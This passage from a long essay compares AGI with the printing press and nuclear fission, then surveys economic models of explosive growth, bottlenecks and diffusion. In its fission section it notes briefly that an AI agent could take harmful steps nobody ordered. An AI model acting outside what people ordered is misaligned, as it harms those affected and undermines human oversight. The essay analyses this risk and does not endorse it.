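In February 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at MIT, published *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* in the *Wall Street Journal*. They expected generative AI to change human thinking more than anything since printing. They argued that printing let scholars publish their reasoning step by step, so others could test each step and teach it. An AI system distils a huge amount of writing into an answer without showing how it got there, so they thought people could end up knowing more than they understand.

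This argument is better than the usual one, that both technologies spread information. It gets some support from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which has taught mathematicians little so far. The gap between knowing and understanding isn't entirely new, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But the gap would matter much more if it became normal in science.

If Kissinger and his co-authors are right, AI could matter as much as print but would reverse part of what print did, so the history of the press is a poor guide to what happens next.

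### Models as a way of using other people's knowledge

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think large AI models closely resemble print, for a reason that doesn't depend on AGI. A cultural technology, such as writing or print, changes how people pass on what they know. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, condenses information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. For example, a buyer can learn from the price of copper that it is scarce without knowing why. Large AI models do some of both, because they condense a vast body of human writing and let users rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is, in effect, getting help from thousands of earlier applicants.

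On this reading a model is not an agent, because it doesn't set goals or revise its beliefs by acting on the world. In a separate note, Shalizi (2025), one of the four co-authors, calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" and classes them with writing, printing and sound recording. Farrell and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether the technology's consequences will match those of print, but that seeing it as a cultural technology gives more reason to expect great consequences, not less. Much as Johns would, they point out that print acquired editors, peer review and libel law because people worked to create them, and they say AI will need equivalents.

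If they are right, the comparison with the printing press applies to today's models and gives little support to claims about AGI, because a press does not do people's work or make discoveries.

Their description looks weaker at the end of 2026 than it did in March 2025, when they wrote that scaling up the models would not turn them into agents. Models have since completed freelance projects and solved open mathematical problems without human help, which a library catalogue cannot do. Farrell and Shalizi restated their view in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, but they focused on language models and acknowledged that this downplays uses such as protein folding. Such uses are hard to fit into a history of libraries and markets. Their point about institutions is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on whether the models are agents.

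### Where the likeness holds

The printing press made books cheaper to copy but not to write, whereas language models make them cheaper to write. In the working paper *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) find that the number of new e-books on Amazon each month nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. Average quality, which they measured mainly by how many readers rated each book, fell. The best 100 releases per category each month were about as good as before, but the next thousand were better because the larger number of releases included more decent books. They estimate that readers could eventually get a quarter to a half more value from the book market.

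AGI would make work cheap to copy, as the press did with text. This is the closest parallel between the two technologies, and it holds under either definition of AGI. Training a model is expensive, as type and a press were, but once a system can do a job, its owner can run another copy for the price of the computing, as OpenAI did thousands of times for Navier–Stokes.

AGI would also be more widely useful than the press. Print reached merchants, lawyers, priests and schoolchildren, but all it did for them was copy text. Dittmar thinks it probably did little to spread industrial techniques, because those travelled with skilled workers. A machine that met the any-task definition would have the skill as well as the instructions, at least for the kinds of work the definition covers.

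The press took decades to have a visible effect on the growth of cities, and people who expect AI to spread slowly often cite this delay. But some of its causes don't apply to AI. Printers had to carry a secret technique from town to town and ship heavy books by cart, while a company can offer a new AI model to much of the world on the day it is ready. The e-book market changed within three years. Other causes of delay, such as the time firms need to reorganise, apply to AI as they did to electricity.

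Some people recognized the importance of printing early, even though its effects took a long time to appear. In 1474, when printing was about 25 years old, Werner Rolewinck praised it for opening "a treasure house of wisdom and knowledge, till now hidden from view" (quoted in VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change*). But he wrote nine years before Luther was born and could hardly have guessed what print would do to the Church.

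The history of the press is therefore a good reason to expect AGI to have political effects that nobody can foresee. AI also differs from the press in who controls it. No guild or government restricted entry in the early decades of printing, so anyone with the money and the know-how could become a printer, and the resulting competition shaped what people read. A handful of companies own the leading AI models, and Farrell and colleagues worry that this will let them keep the gains at the expense of the people whose writing the models depend on. Such concentrated ownership might also make AI easier for a government to control than printing was for Leo X, although models that anyone can download make that harder.

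### What a press cannot do

The biggest difference between the press and AGI is that a press produces no knowledge. Rolewinck's treasure house held what people already knew, and Eisenstein's argument is about what human readers did once they could compare more books. Print helped Copernicus, but he had to work out himself that the earth goes round the sun. Tom Wheeler's Brookings essay makes much the same distinction, crediting Gutenberg with releasing ideas and AI with reaching new conclusions.

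AGI would therefore resemble the printing press least if it met the science definition. The effects of print depended on how many people had something new to write. A machine that made discoveries would remove that limit, and we can't learn from the history of the press what would happen then. That history may still help us understand what would happen to the discoveries, since somebody would have to read, check and use them. Mathematicians facing OpenAI's hundreds of manuscripts are in a similar position to the early readers Johns describes.

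An intermediate case is Farrell and colleagues' suggestion that models could find connections across fields that no single person has read widely enough to notice. Eisenstein thought print did something similar for scholars, but here the model would do the comparing. If most of AI's discoveries are of this kind, print will be a better guide to the science definition than it seems. Proofs that combine known methods in new ways may already be an example, but a theory as new as general relativity would not be.

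## What nuclear fission changed, and how far AGI resembles it

Printing was slow to show its effects, but nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, went from a puzzling laboratory result to the destruction of two cities in under seven years. Fission changed war and diplomacy far more than the economy, so it is an awkward comparison for a machine that could do most kinds of work.

### From moonshine to the bomb

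Physicists knew early in the twentieth century that atoms hold an enormous amount of energy, but they had no way to release it. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said that anyone who expected to use it with the methods then available was "talking moonshine". He had good reason to say so, because his colleagues had split lithium atoms with a beam of protons the year before, but only about one proton in 100 million hit its target (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986, *Nuclear Fission*). At that rate, even a low-voltage beam consumed about 100,000 times more energy than the atoms released.

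Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Rutherford's colleagues needed new projectiles for every atom they split, and Szilard, by his own account, thought of a way round this while crossing a street. If an element gave off two neutrons (uncharged particles from the nucleus) each time it absorbed one, every split would supply the projectiles for the next. Szilard didn't know which element would do this (he suspected beryllium, wrongly), but he patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

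In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann fired neutrons at uranium in Berlin and found barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner, a former colleague who had escaped to Sweden, worked out the reason with her nephew Otto Frisch over Christmas. Their paper, *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939), compares the nucleus to a drop of liquid. An extra neutron makes the drop wobble and stretch until it splits, and the two halves fly apart because both carry a positive charge. Meitner and Frisch calculated that each split releases about 200 million electronvolts, more than ten times what splitting a lithium atom gave.

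By March 1939, groups in Paris and New York had found that splitting uranium releases enough neutrons to keep the reaction going, according to *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, a timeline from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In February 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only about 5 kg of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. The true figure was several times higher, but their estimate suggested that a bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The United States tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, then destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

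### How a chain reaction grows

The multiplication factor of a chain reaction, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. After n generations, the number of neutrons is kⁿ times the original number.

*CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text on Canadian reactors, gives an example that starts with 100 neutrons. If k is 0.95, there are 95 in the next generation, about 90 in the one after, and only one after about 90 generations. If k is 1.05, there are 13,150 after 100 generations, or about a tenth of a second. If k is exactly 1, the number stays at 100 and the power is steady.

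Some neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium or get absorbed by other materials. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes and k goes up. The amount of uranium at which k reaches 1 is the critical mass. In September 1941 Fermi built a stack of uranium and graphite measuring 8 by 8 by 11 feet, with disappointing results. Fifteen months later, k rose above 1 in a larger stack of purer materials.

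Reactor operators keep k very close to 1, for example by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. Bomb designers want k as high as possible. If k were 2, a single neutron could start a chain reaction that splits about a kilogram of uranium within about 80 generations. In a bomb, those generations take less than a millionth of a second, and the last one releases half of the energy.

### Explosive power per kilogram

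A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. Splitting one atom releases 200 million electronvolts, so splitting all of them would release about 80 million megajoules. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists nearly the same figure for uranium and 4.6 megajoules for a kilogram of TNT, so uranium holds about 17 million times as much energy as the same mass of TNT.

The gain per kilogram of bomb was much smaller. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, weighed about 4,700 kg and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tons of TNT:

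21,000,000 kg of TNT ÷ 4,700 kg of bomb ≈ 4,500

Most of that weight was casing and conventional explosive. The bomb used plutonium, another material that splits easily, and only about a kilogram of it split. Even so, Fat Man was more than 2,000 times as powerful for its weight as the best earlier explosives, which were about twice as powerful as TNT.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. According to Grace (2015), the power of explosives had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, or at most once every 550 years. Fat Man added eleven doublings, which would have taken over 6,000 years at that rate. Other assumptions about the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years. AI Impacts wrongly treats Fat Man as the first nuclear weapon, but this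 makes little difference because the Hiroshima bomb was about 3,400 times as powerful as TNT for its weight.

The bombs were not clearly a bargain, however. AI Impacts estimated the cost of producing the same explosive energy in different ways.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in about 2014 dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One additional atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
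| The first nine atomic bombs, including the cost of developing them | $111,000 |
| 3,000 nuclear weapons that the US planned in 2013 | $400 |

These estimates are weak. The cost of an additional bomb comes from a remark that a pilot reportedly made to an admiral just before take-off, and the prices for conventional explosives leave out the rest of the bomb. Energy is also an imperfect measure of a bomb's military value. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares cost per death, and finds that nuclear bombing was competitive with firebombing during the war, even with development costs included, and about ten times cheaper by 1950. So the cost advantage probably arrived over several years, while explosive power for a given weight jumped all at once.

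### War and diplomacy

The two bombs dropped on Japan killed more than 100,000 people. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and testing peaked in 1962, when countries set off 178 nuclear explosions, about one every two days, according to *The rise and fall of nuclear weapons testing* (2026). All but four were American or Soviet. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, with a force of 50 million tons of TNT, more than 2,000 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads. Nine countries still have about 12,000 between them.

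No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the nuclear powers have avoided full-scale war with one another. Many people credit deterrence, because a government that expects nuclear retaliation has a strong reason not to attack. That is plausible, but we have only one history to judge by, and after two world wars these countries had other reasons for caution. AI Impacts quotes *Atomic Audit*, a Brookings study of American nuclear spending, as saying that the weapons cost the country more than $5 trillion in about fifty years and that nobody ever validated the assumption that they were cheap.

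Nuclear weapons also changed diplomacy, and they have their own branch of international law, as few other technologies do. Governments agreed in 1963 to stop testing the weapons in the atmosphere, and a 1968 treaty limits who may have them and lets inspectors check civilian nuclear sites.

### The electricity that was going to be almost free

Hopes for atomic energy were far broader than war. After Rutherford's colleagues split lithium in 1932, Badash and colleagues report, one newspaper expected "the complete abolition of irksome manual labour". The chemist Francis Aston had said ten years earlier that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that people's children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". (Some historians think he had fusion in mind, the joining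 of light atoms, which still doesn't power anyone's home.)

Nuclear power now supplies about 9% of the world's electricity, down from about 17% in the mid-1990s. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so nuclear power provides roughly 2% of the total. It matters much more in France, where it generates about two-thirds of the electricity, but people there still pay for electricity by the amount they use.

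The physicists were right about the energy in the fuel, but fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. Most of the cost comes from building the power station, paying interest on the loans and keeping the station safe. The wires to people's homes cost the same however the electricity is generated. Similarly, whether AGI would make everything cheap depends partly on how much of each product's price pays for thinking.

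### Two kinds of threshold

People who compare AGI with fission may mean that it will arrive suddenly, surprise the experts, start a race between countries, or endanger everyone. The claim about suddenness is the most confusing because fission involved two different jumps. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes the moment a particular pile of uranium passes its critical mass from the huge improvement in explosives between 1940 and 1945.

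Yudkowsky and others who use the analogy usually mean the pile. Suppose each improvement to an AI system helps to produce others. If 100 improvements lead to 95 more of the same size, those to about 90, and so on, the process will die out after about 2,000 in total. If the first 100 lead to 105, and the ratio holds, it will keep growing. This is a sensible way to think about AI that does AI research, but nobody has measured k for it, meaning the average number of further improvements each one leads to. In a reactor, k depends on the materials and their arrangement, which engineers can measure, but in research it might fall as the easy ideas run out.

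The jump in explosives came instead from the large difference in the energy that chemical and nuclear reactions release. Grace lists nothing between compressed hydrogen, at 142 megajoules per kilogram, and the radioactive decay of tritium, at more than 580,000. Critical mass explains little of the jump. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until fission was discovered, so even if weak nuclear bombs had appeared immediately afterward and improved steadily until 1945, explosives would still have made about 1,000 years of ordinary progress each year.

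Grace also argues that weak nuclear bombs were never really an option, because without enough material the reaction doesn't start. A reader objected that the US later built the Davy Crockett, which had the force of only 10 tons of TNT. But it weighed less than 40 kg, so it was hundreds of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

AI has had plenty of weak versions. Companies have sold general but unreliable systems for years, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index climbed to 41% in several steps. This progress was very fast, but customers and governments could watch it happen. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is the closest thing to a jump, though the benchmark measures skill at one kind of game. AI could still jump later. Grace notes that nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm, so one good idea could spread at once.

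People who want warning of a jump in AI progress might do best to watch prices. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they work hard for every small improvement. Armies cared more about the cost of explosives than their weight, and cost seems to have changed less abruptly. If AI follows the same pattern, the cost of doing a job will be easier to forecast than the highest score on a new test.

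### Why fission surprised the experts

Einstein and Niels Bohr shared Rutherford's scepticism about atomic energy. Einstein dismissed the hope of it in 1934, and Bohr said in 1936 that it seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. Atomic Archive notes that Fermi split uranium in 1934 without realising it. He thought he had made new, heavier elements, and he received a Nobel Prize for them in the same month that Hahn and Strassmann found the barium.

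Even after that, Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book Yudkowsky co-wrote about the dangers of AI, says that Fermi first responded to Szilard's idea with "Nuts!" He meant that it was a remote possibility, which he put at 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means people may die. Rabi was right, and the same applies to AGI. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave an 11% chance that AI would reach the highest level of Silver's scale by 2040, which is too high to ignore.

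These stories show that an expert's doubts don't rule out a development, but they don't show that it will happen. The enthusiasts were often wrong too. In 1900 the chemist Henry Bolton wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and in 1933 a Berlin physicist was still optimistic about experiments that had used lightning on a Swiss mountaintop to try to smash atoms. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to release atomic energy, but only after they had travelled to the moon.

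The sceptics and the enthusiasts did agree about how much energy was in the atom. In 1903 Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity, called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives". In 1919 the engineer Charles Parsons said that radium held 2.5 million times the energy of the same weight of TNT. Physicists worked this out from the heat that radium gave off, and later from small differences in the weights of atoms. They didn't know how to release the energy, but once they found a way, they could estimate what a bomb would do before anyone had built one.

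No such calculation exists for AGI. Developers can forecast fairly well how much better a larger model will predict text, but not which jobs it will be able to do or what it will discover. The human brain is proof that general intelligence is physically possible, much as the sun was proof to the astronomer Arthur Eddington that nature could release the energy in atoms. But no one can tell from the brain how far beyond human ability a machine could go, or how much difference that would make. Forecasts of AGI's effects therefore rest on much weaker evidence than Szilard had in 1939.

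### Races, and what a country needs to enter one

The first nuclear race began with fear of a rival. Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939 that Germany might be working on a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, but the Nuclear Museum says that it had little money and that American scientists' doubts held it back. By March 1940 Szilard and Fermi had received $6,000 for experiments. AIP concludes that the much larger sums of later years came only because people feared a Nazi weapon. Germany never came close to making one. Fear of a rival can therefore speed up a country's work even when the rival is far behind, and the same could be true when a company or government says it has to hurry because of somebody else.

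Some physicists tried to slow nuclear research by keeping work on chain reactions out of the journals. Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes their attempt in the spring of 1939. It failed that spring, after the group in Paris published its neutron measurements.

Companies such as OpenAI are leading the AI race, and they have to show people what their systems can do to win customers. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, by contrast had one buyer and could keep its product secret.

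The materials also differ. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes a large industrial plant. In 1940 the physicist Franz Simon estimated that a plant to produce one kilogram a day would cost £5 million. That scarcity makes controls on nuclear weapons workable, since inspectors can look for such plants and count the material that comes out.

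Anyone who obtains the files of a trained AI model can copy them for almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. Computer chips are the closest equivalent to uranium-235, because training a leading model takes so many of them. Governments can track large orders of chips, so control is possible for a time. But while a bomb will always need a minimum amount of uranium, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling as methods improve, so a ban on AGI would probably become harder to enforce each year.

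### One use or many

Fission endangers everyone because a few governments could use it to kill hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon. The danger was obvious after Hiroshima, and even enemies could agree on what the weapon did. People still disagree about whether AGI would be dangerous at all. If it were, the danger could take more forms, because an AI agent can take harmful steps that nobody ordered, while someone has to decide to fire a missile. But people want AGI mostly for useful work, whereas a bomb is made to destroy things. The comparison gives a good idea of how bad the worst outcome from AGI could be, but little idea of how likely it is.

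AGI resembles fission least in its range of uses. Fission has few uses besides bombs, such as power stations, submarines and medical isotopes, so it could transform war but leave most jobs as they were. A machine that met the any-task definition would have thousands of uses, and if it were cheap enough for people to adopt, its economic effects would probably be far larger than fission's. Those effects might also come without any single event as unmistakable as Hiroshima.

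A machine that met the science definition would be more like the physicists who made the bomb possible than like the bomb itself. Fission was one of many discoveries they and their colleagues made in the 1930s, and nobody knew beforehand that it would be the one to change the world. A machine that made many discoveries might never find anything comparable to fission, or it might find several, and its owners would have no more warning than Hahn and Strassmann had.

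## What would follow if machines could do any human task

Machines that met the any-task definition would let people manufacture labour. Printing and fission did not, since presses needed printers and reactors need operators. The number of workers in a country depends mostly on how many children people had a generation earlier, so nobody can produce another million electricians by next year. If machines could do everything an electrician does, people could build the equivalent of those workers, given enough chips, robots and power. This is the main economic argument for ranking AGI above most past technologies.

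### Why it matters that people could build workers

Economists often describe a country's output with a simple formula:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is labour. A covers whatever makes capital and labour more productive, such as better technology. The exponent a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which is about a third in rich countries. The examples below use 0.35.

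| Change | Calculation | Output compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times the capital, same labour | 10^0.35 | 2.2 times |
| A hundred times the capital, same labour | 100^0.35 | 5 times |
| Ten times the capital and ten times the labour | 10^0.35 × 10^0.65 | 10 times |

If a bakery bought ten times as many ovens without hiring anyone, its bakers wouldn't have time to fill them all. If it also had ten times as many bakers, it could bake ten times as much bread.

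The same difference affects how fast an economy grows. When investment can buy only capital, each round adds less output than the one before, so growth from investment fades. It needn't fade if investment can also buy workers. Suppose every $100 spent on a balanced mix of machines and AI workers adds $50 a year to output. A country that invested a fifth of its output would then grow by 10% a year (0.2 × 0.5) until it ran short of something else, such as land or energy. New ideas would raise A and add to this growth.

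### How fast the economy might grow

The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. Researchers use "explosive growth" to mean about ten times that rate. At 30% a year, the economy would double in under three years.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) points out that extra output used to produce extra labour. Until about 1880, richer societies had more people, who had more ideas and produced still more. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. Then people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they got richer, and income per person in the leading economies began to grow steadily at about 2% a year. Robots that could do any worker's job for less would restore the link between output and labour.

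Davidson thinks the chance that such robots would lead to explosive growth is more than a third. He multiplies this by a chance of more than 30% that AI gets that far in time, and concludes that the chance of explosive growth by 2100 is over 10%. An appendix to the report puts it at about 30%. The two figures are compatible, but they give very different impressions when quoted separately. He admits that the ancient data are poor, and that growth may not have sped up at all between 5000 BC and 1500.

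Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. One of their calculations leaves out technological progress altogether. In it, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that can replace an average American worker costs no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They start from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second. At the chip prices of the time, that much computing would cost about $15,000, and a saving rate of 20% would be enough.

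That result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain does 10^16 operations a second, which is also a credible estimate, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. Even with the lower estimate, the paper's figures for chips imply a cost of about $37,500, including three years' electricity, and a saving rate of 38%. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, and the paper mentions industrial robots that cost around $100,000 each. However, it also says that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. At that rate, underestimating the brain's speed by a factor of ten would delay the result by only about eight years.

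Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an objection to the whole approach. When a population doubles, output can double because there are twice as many people to supply with the same things. AI workers would have to supply the same number of people with more, and someone with a good kitchen has little use for nine others. They answer that the rich already consume many times as much as most people, so bringing everyone up to that level would raise output enormously without any new inventions.

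In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) expects less dramatic growth. He defines AGI as knowing how to do all valuable work, including physical work, with computing power and the machines it controls. In his model, machines eventually take over all the work that growth depends on. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power, so growth is explosive only if computing power grows explosively. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, while Erdil and Besiroglu let people spend their extra output on building more of it. This difference accounts for much of the gap between their conclusions.

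In Restrepo's model, nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to replace them with computing. If a bookkeeper's work takes $30 of computing an hour, the bookkeeper can't earn more than $30 an hour, however rich everyone else becomes. Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero as computing grows. Suppose all human work is equivalent to 100 units of computing. If the economy also has 300 units of actual computing, workers can earn at most a quarter of all income, and that limit falls to 1% if it has 9,900 units.

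Total wages would still be higher than before AGI, in his model, because workers could always carry on producing things the old way among themselves. Restrepo concedes that this may fail if they have to compete with machines for land and energy. It is also a claim about workers as a group. When machines master the last task in some trade, wages in that trade can fall overnight. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, though a forecast that most income will go to the owners of computing is hardly an advertisement.)

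If any of this is right, AGI would end the scarcity of labor, which electricity and the steam engine never did. They raised what a worker could produce, but workers remained scarce and so were still well worth paying.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose a solicitor spends half her time drafting documents and the other half in court and with clients. If software makes the drafting instant, she can take on twice as many cases, but no more than that, even if the software is perfect. In general, if tasks that take a share s of the time become instant, the whole job speeds up by at most

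1 / (1 − s)

Automating half the work gives a factor of 2. Automating 90% gives 10, and 99% gives 100.

Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, although computers can do the inversion very quickly.

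Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and that nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' share of GDP. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is zero for wheels and car bodies, because a factory that has run out of bodies can't use extra wheels. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the economy's tasks.

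If cognitive work is about half of all labour, or a third of GDP, then by one estimate doing all of it infinitely well would raise GDP by only 18%. Doing the same for software, about 2% of GDP, would add less than 1%.

These figures are very sensitive to σ. At 0.5, automating cognitive work would raise GDP by 50%, and at 0.75 by 238%. They also depend on the assumption that nothing else changes, so people whose work is automated don't move to the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that all the resources freed by automation, including workers, do move to those tasks. With σ at 0.5, they find that cheaply automating 90% of tasks could raise output a hundredfold, compared with tenfold under the formula above.

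The same change of assumption would raise the 18% for cognitive work to nearly 80%. Neither extreme is realistic. Many displaced accountants would find other work, but not all of them would become good electricians, and an office block would not work well as a hospital. Even 80% would be far from explosive growth unless it happened within a couple of years.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate typical of American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 would be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060 in the model. No real economy could do that, so the result means that the model has stopped applying. Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers in their draft may change,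 and some of the numbers depend on asking ChatGPT which tasks American industries automated in each year, an approach they call heroic.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to bottlenecks like these. That seems right, since both sides use much the same formulas but disagree about how much work will be left for people.

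Jones notes, however, that bottlenecks may make AI more dangerous, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one part of a system. An AI that was superhuman at programming and nothing else would do little for GDP, but it could help someone hack the financial system.

### What AGI would leave for people to do

If a machine could do any human task, no part of the work would have to stay at human speed, so there would be no limit on the speed-up. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes in their model if machines eventually do every task. If people must do 5% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti guess is 0.5% a year. The labour argument therefore depends on whether machines take over the last few per cent of the work, which people could keep doing for several reasons.

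The first is physical work, which the definitions used by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute leave out. A machine could meet those definitions and still be unable to rewire an old house or run a kindergarten. Such a machine would do roughly what Jones and Tonetti call cognitive work, and the estimates of 18% to 80% would be a better guide to its effects than the forecasts of 30% growth a year. Good robots could do the physical work, but the world would need hundreds of millions of them, and building that many would take factories, metal and time.

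Price matters just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows AI workers to cost up to five times as much as humans. At that price, few employers would buy them, and the country's supply of labour would barely change. Even cheap AI workers need hardware, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computers then in the world could run at most 100 million of them.

Laws could also create a bottleneck that no improvement in AI could remove, for example by requiring a human judge in every court or a human doctor to approve every prescription. Erdil and Besiroglu think that regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for relaxing it would be so large. They compare such regulation to Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machinery to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting exports of machines from the 1780s to the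 1840s. People smuggled out the machines and the blueprints until Parliament gave up. Davidson adds that one country removing its restrictions would be enough for explosive growth.

The British comparison has a weakness, because Britain was trying to keep machines from other countries that wanted them, while a country that required human judges would be restricting itself. Plenty of such rules have lasted for centuries, and licensed professions would have good reason to defend them. Law seems more likely to keep certain jobs for people than to stop AGI from spreading through farming, mining or manufacturing.

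People may also prefer that humans do some tasks. Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as people claim. He imagines an AI system that matches the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. Some would, but perhaps fewer than now say they would.

If people prefer some work to be done by humans, the effect on growth depends on the kind of work. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing without more of it, or without its price rising out of all proportion. Growing food and producing energy are probably bottlenecks. He calls other work supplementary, and suggests that this may include hospitality, crafts and live performance. Chess programs, for example, have beaten the best humans for decades, and people still pay to watch humans play, but the rest of the economy can grow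 without more chess matches. Care for the old is harder to classify. If people came to spend most of their income on human carers, the slow growth of that work would slow the whole economy's growth, however cheap everything else became.

Land and energy would eventually run short. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and that built-up land could grow nearly a hundredfold. An economy growing by 30% a year would expand a hundredfold in under 18 years, so these limits would allow explosive growth only for a short period.

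### How long firms would take to use it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread at about the speed of electricity or the internet. They still consider AI important, despite calling it "normal". They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into actual use. Diffusion is slow, especially where mistakes can kill, because people have to learn new habits and firms have to reorganise and satisfy regulators.

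The companion essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) concludes that no level of ability would bring large economic effects by itself. It contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. The first bomb test showed clearly that the weapon worked, and within weeks it changed what governments could do. If a company announced that it had built AGI, little would change until other firms had found uses for it.

Their best evidence is the slow electrification of American factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1899, and only a little over half by the early 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with one big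 motor, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper, single-storey buildings. These changes required a new factory, and owners whose old one still worked well saw no reason to hurry.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) makes a similar but broader claim, that societies absorbed writing, printing, nuclear weapons and the internet by building new institutions around them. This is true, but machines that could do any human task could also help build those institutions, which none of the earlier technologies could do.

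The strongest reply to the argument from diffusion is that a machine able to do any human task could also do the work of adoption. Unlike an electric motor, it could redesign the factory, write the training manual and fill in the regulator's forms. A firm might not need to reorganise at all, because it could give the machine a job as it would a new employee. If old firms were slow, new ones could start with AI workers and undercut them.

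Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right about some of the delay. An AI lawyer can't speed up a court's calendar, a drug trial has to last long enough for side effects to appear, and customers need time to learn whom to trust. Data centres and power stations also take years to build, so early AGI might be too scarce for most firms to get much of it. They also seem right about milestones, since the day a system first met the definition would probably be ordinary for nearly everyone. But we couldn't infer from that how much would have changed twenty years later.

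The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He starts from a finding that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and estimates that firms will find it worthwhile to automate a little under a quarter of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that by an average cost saving of about 14% gives a rise in productivity of roughly 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over ten years.

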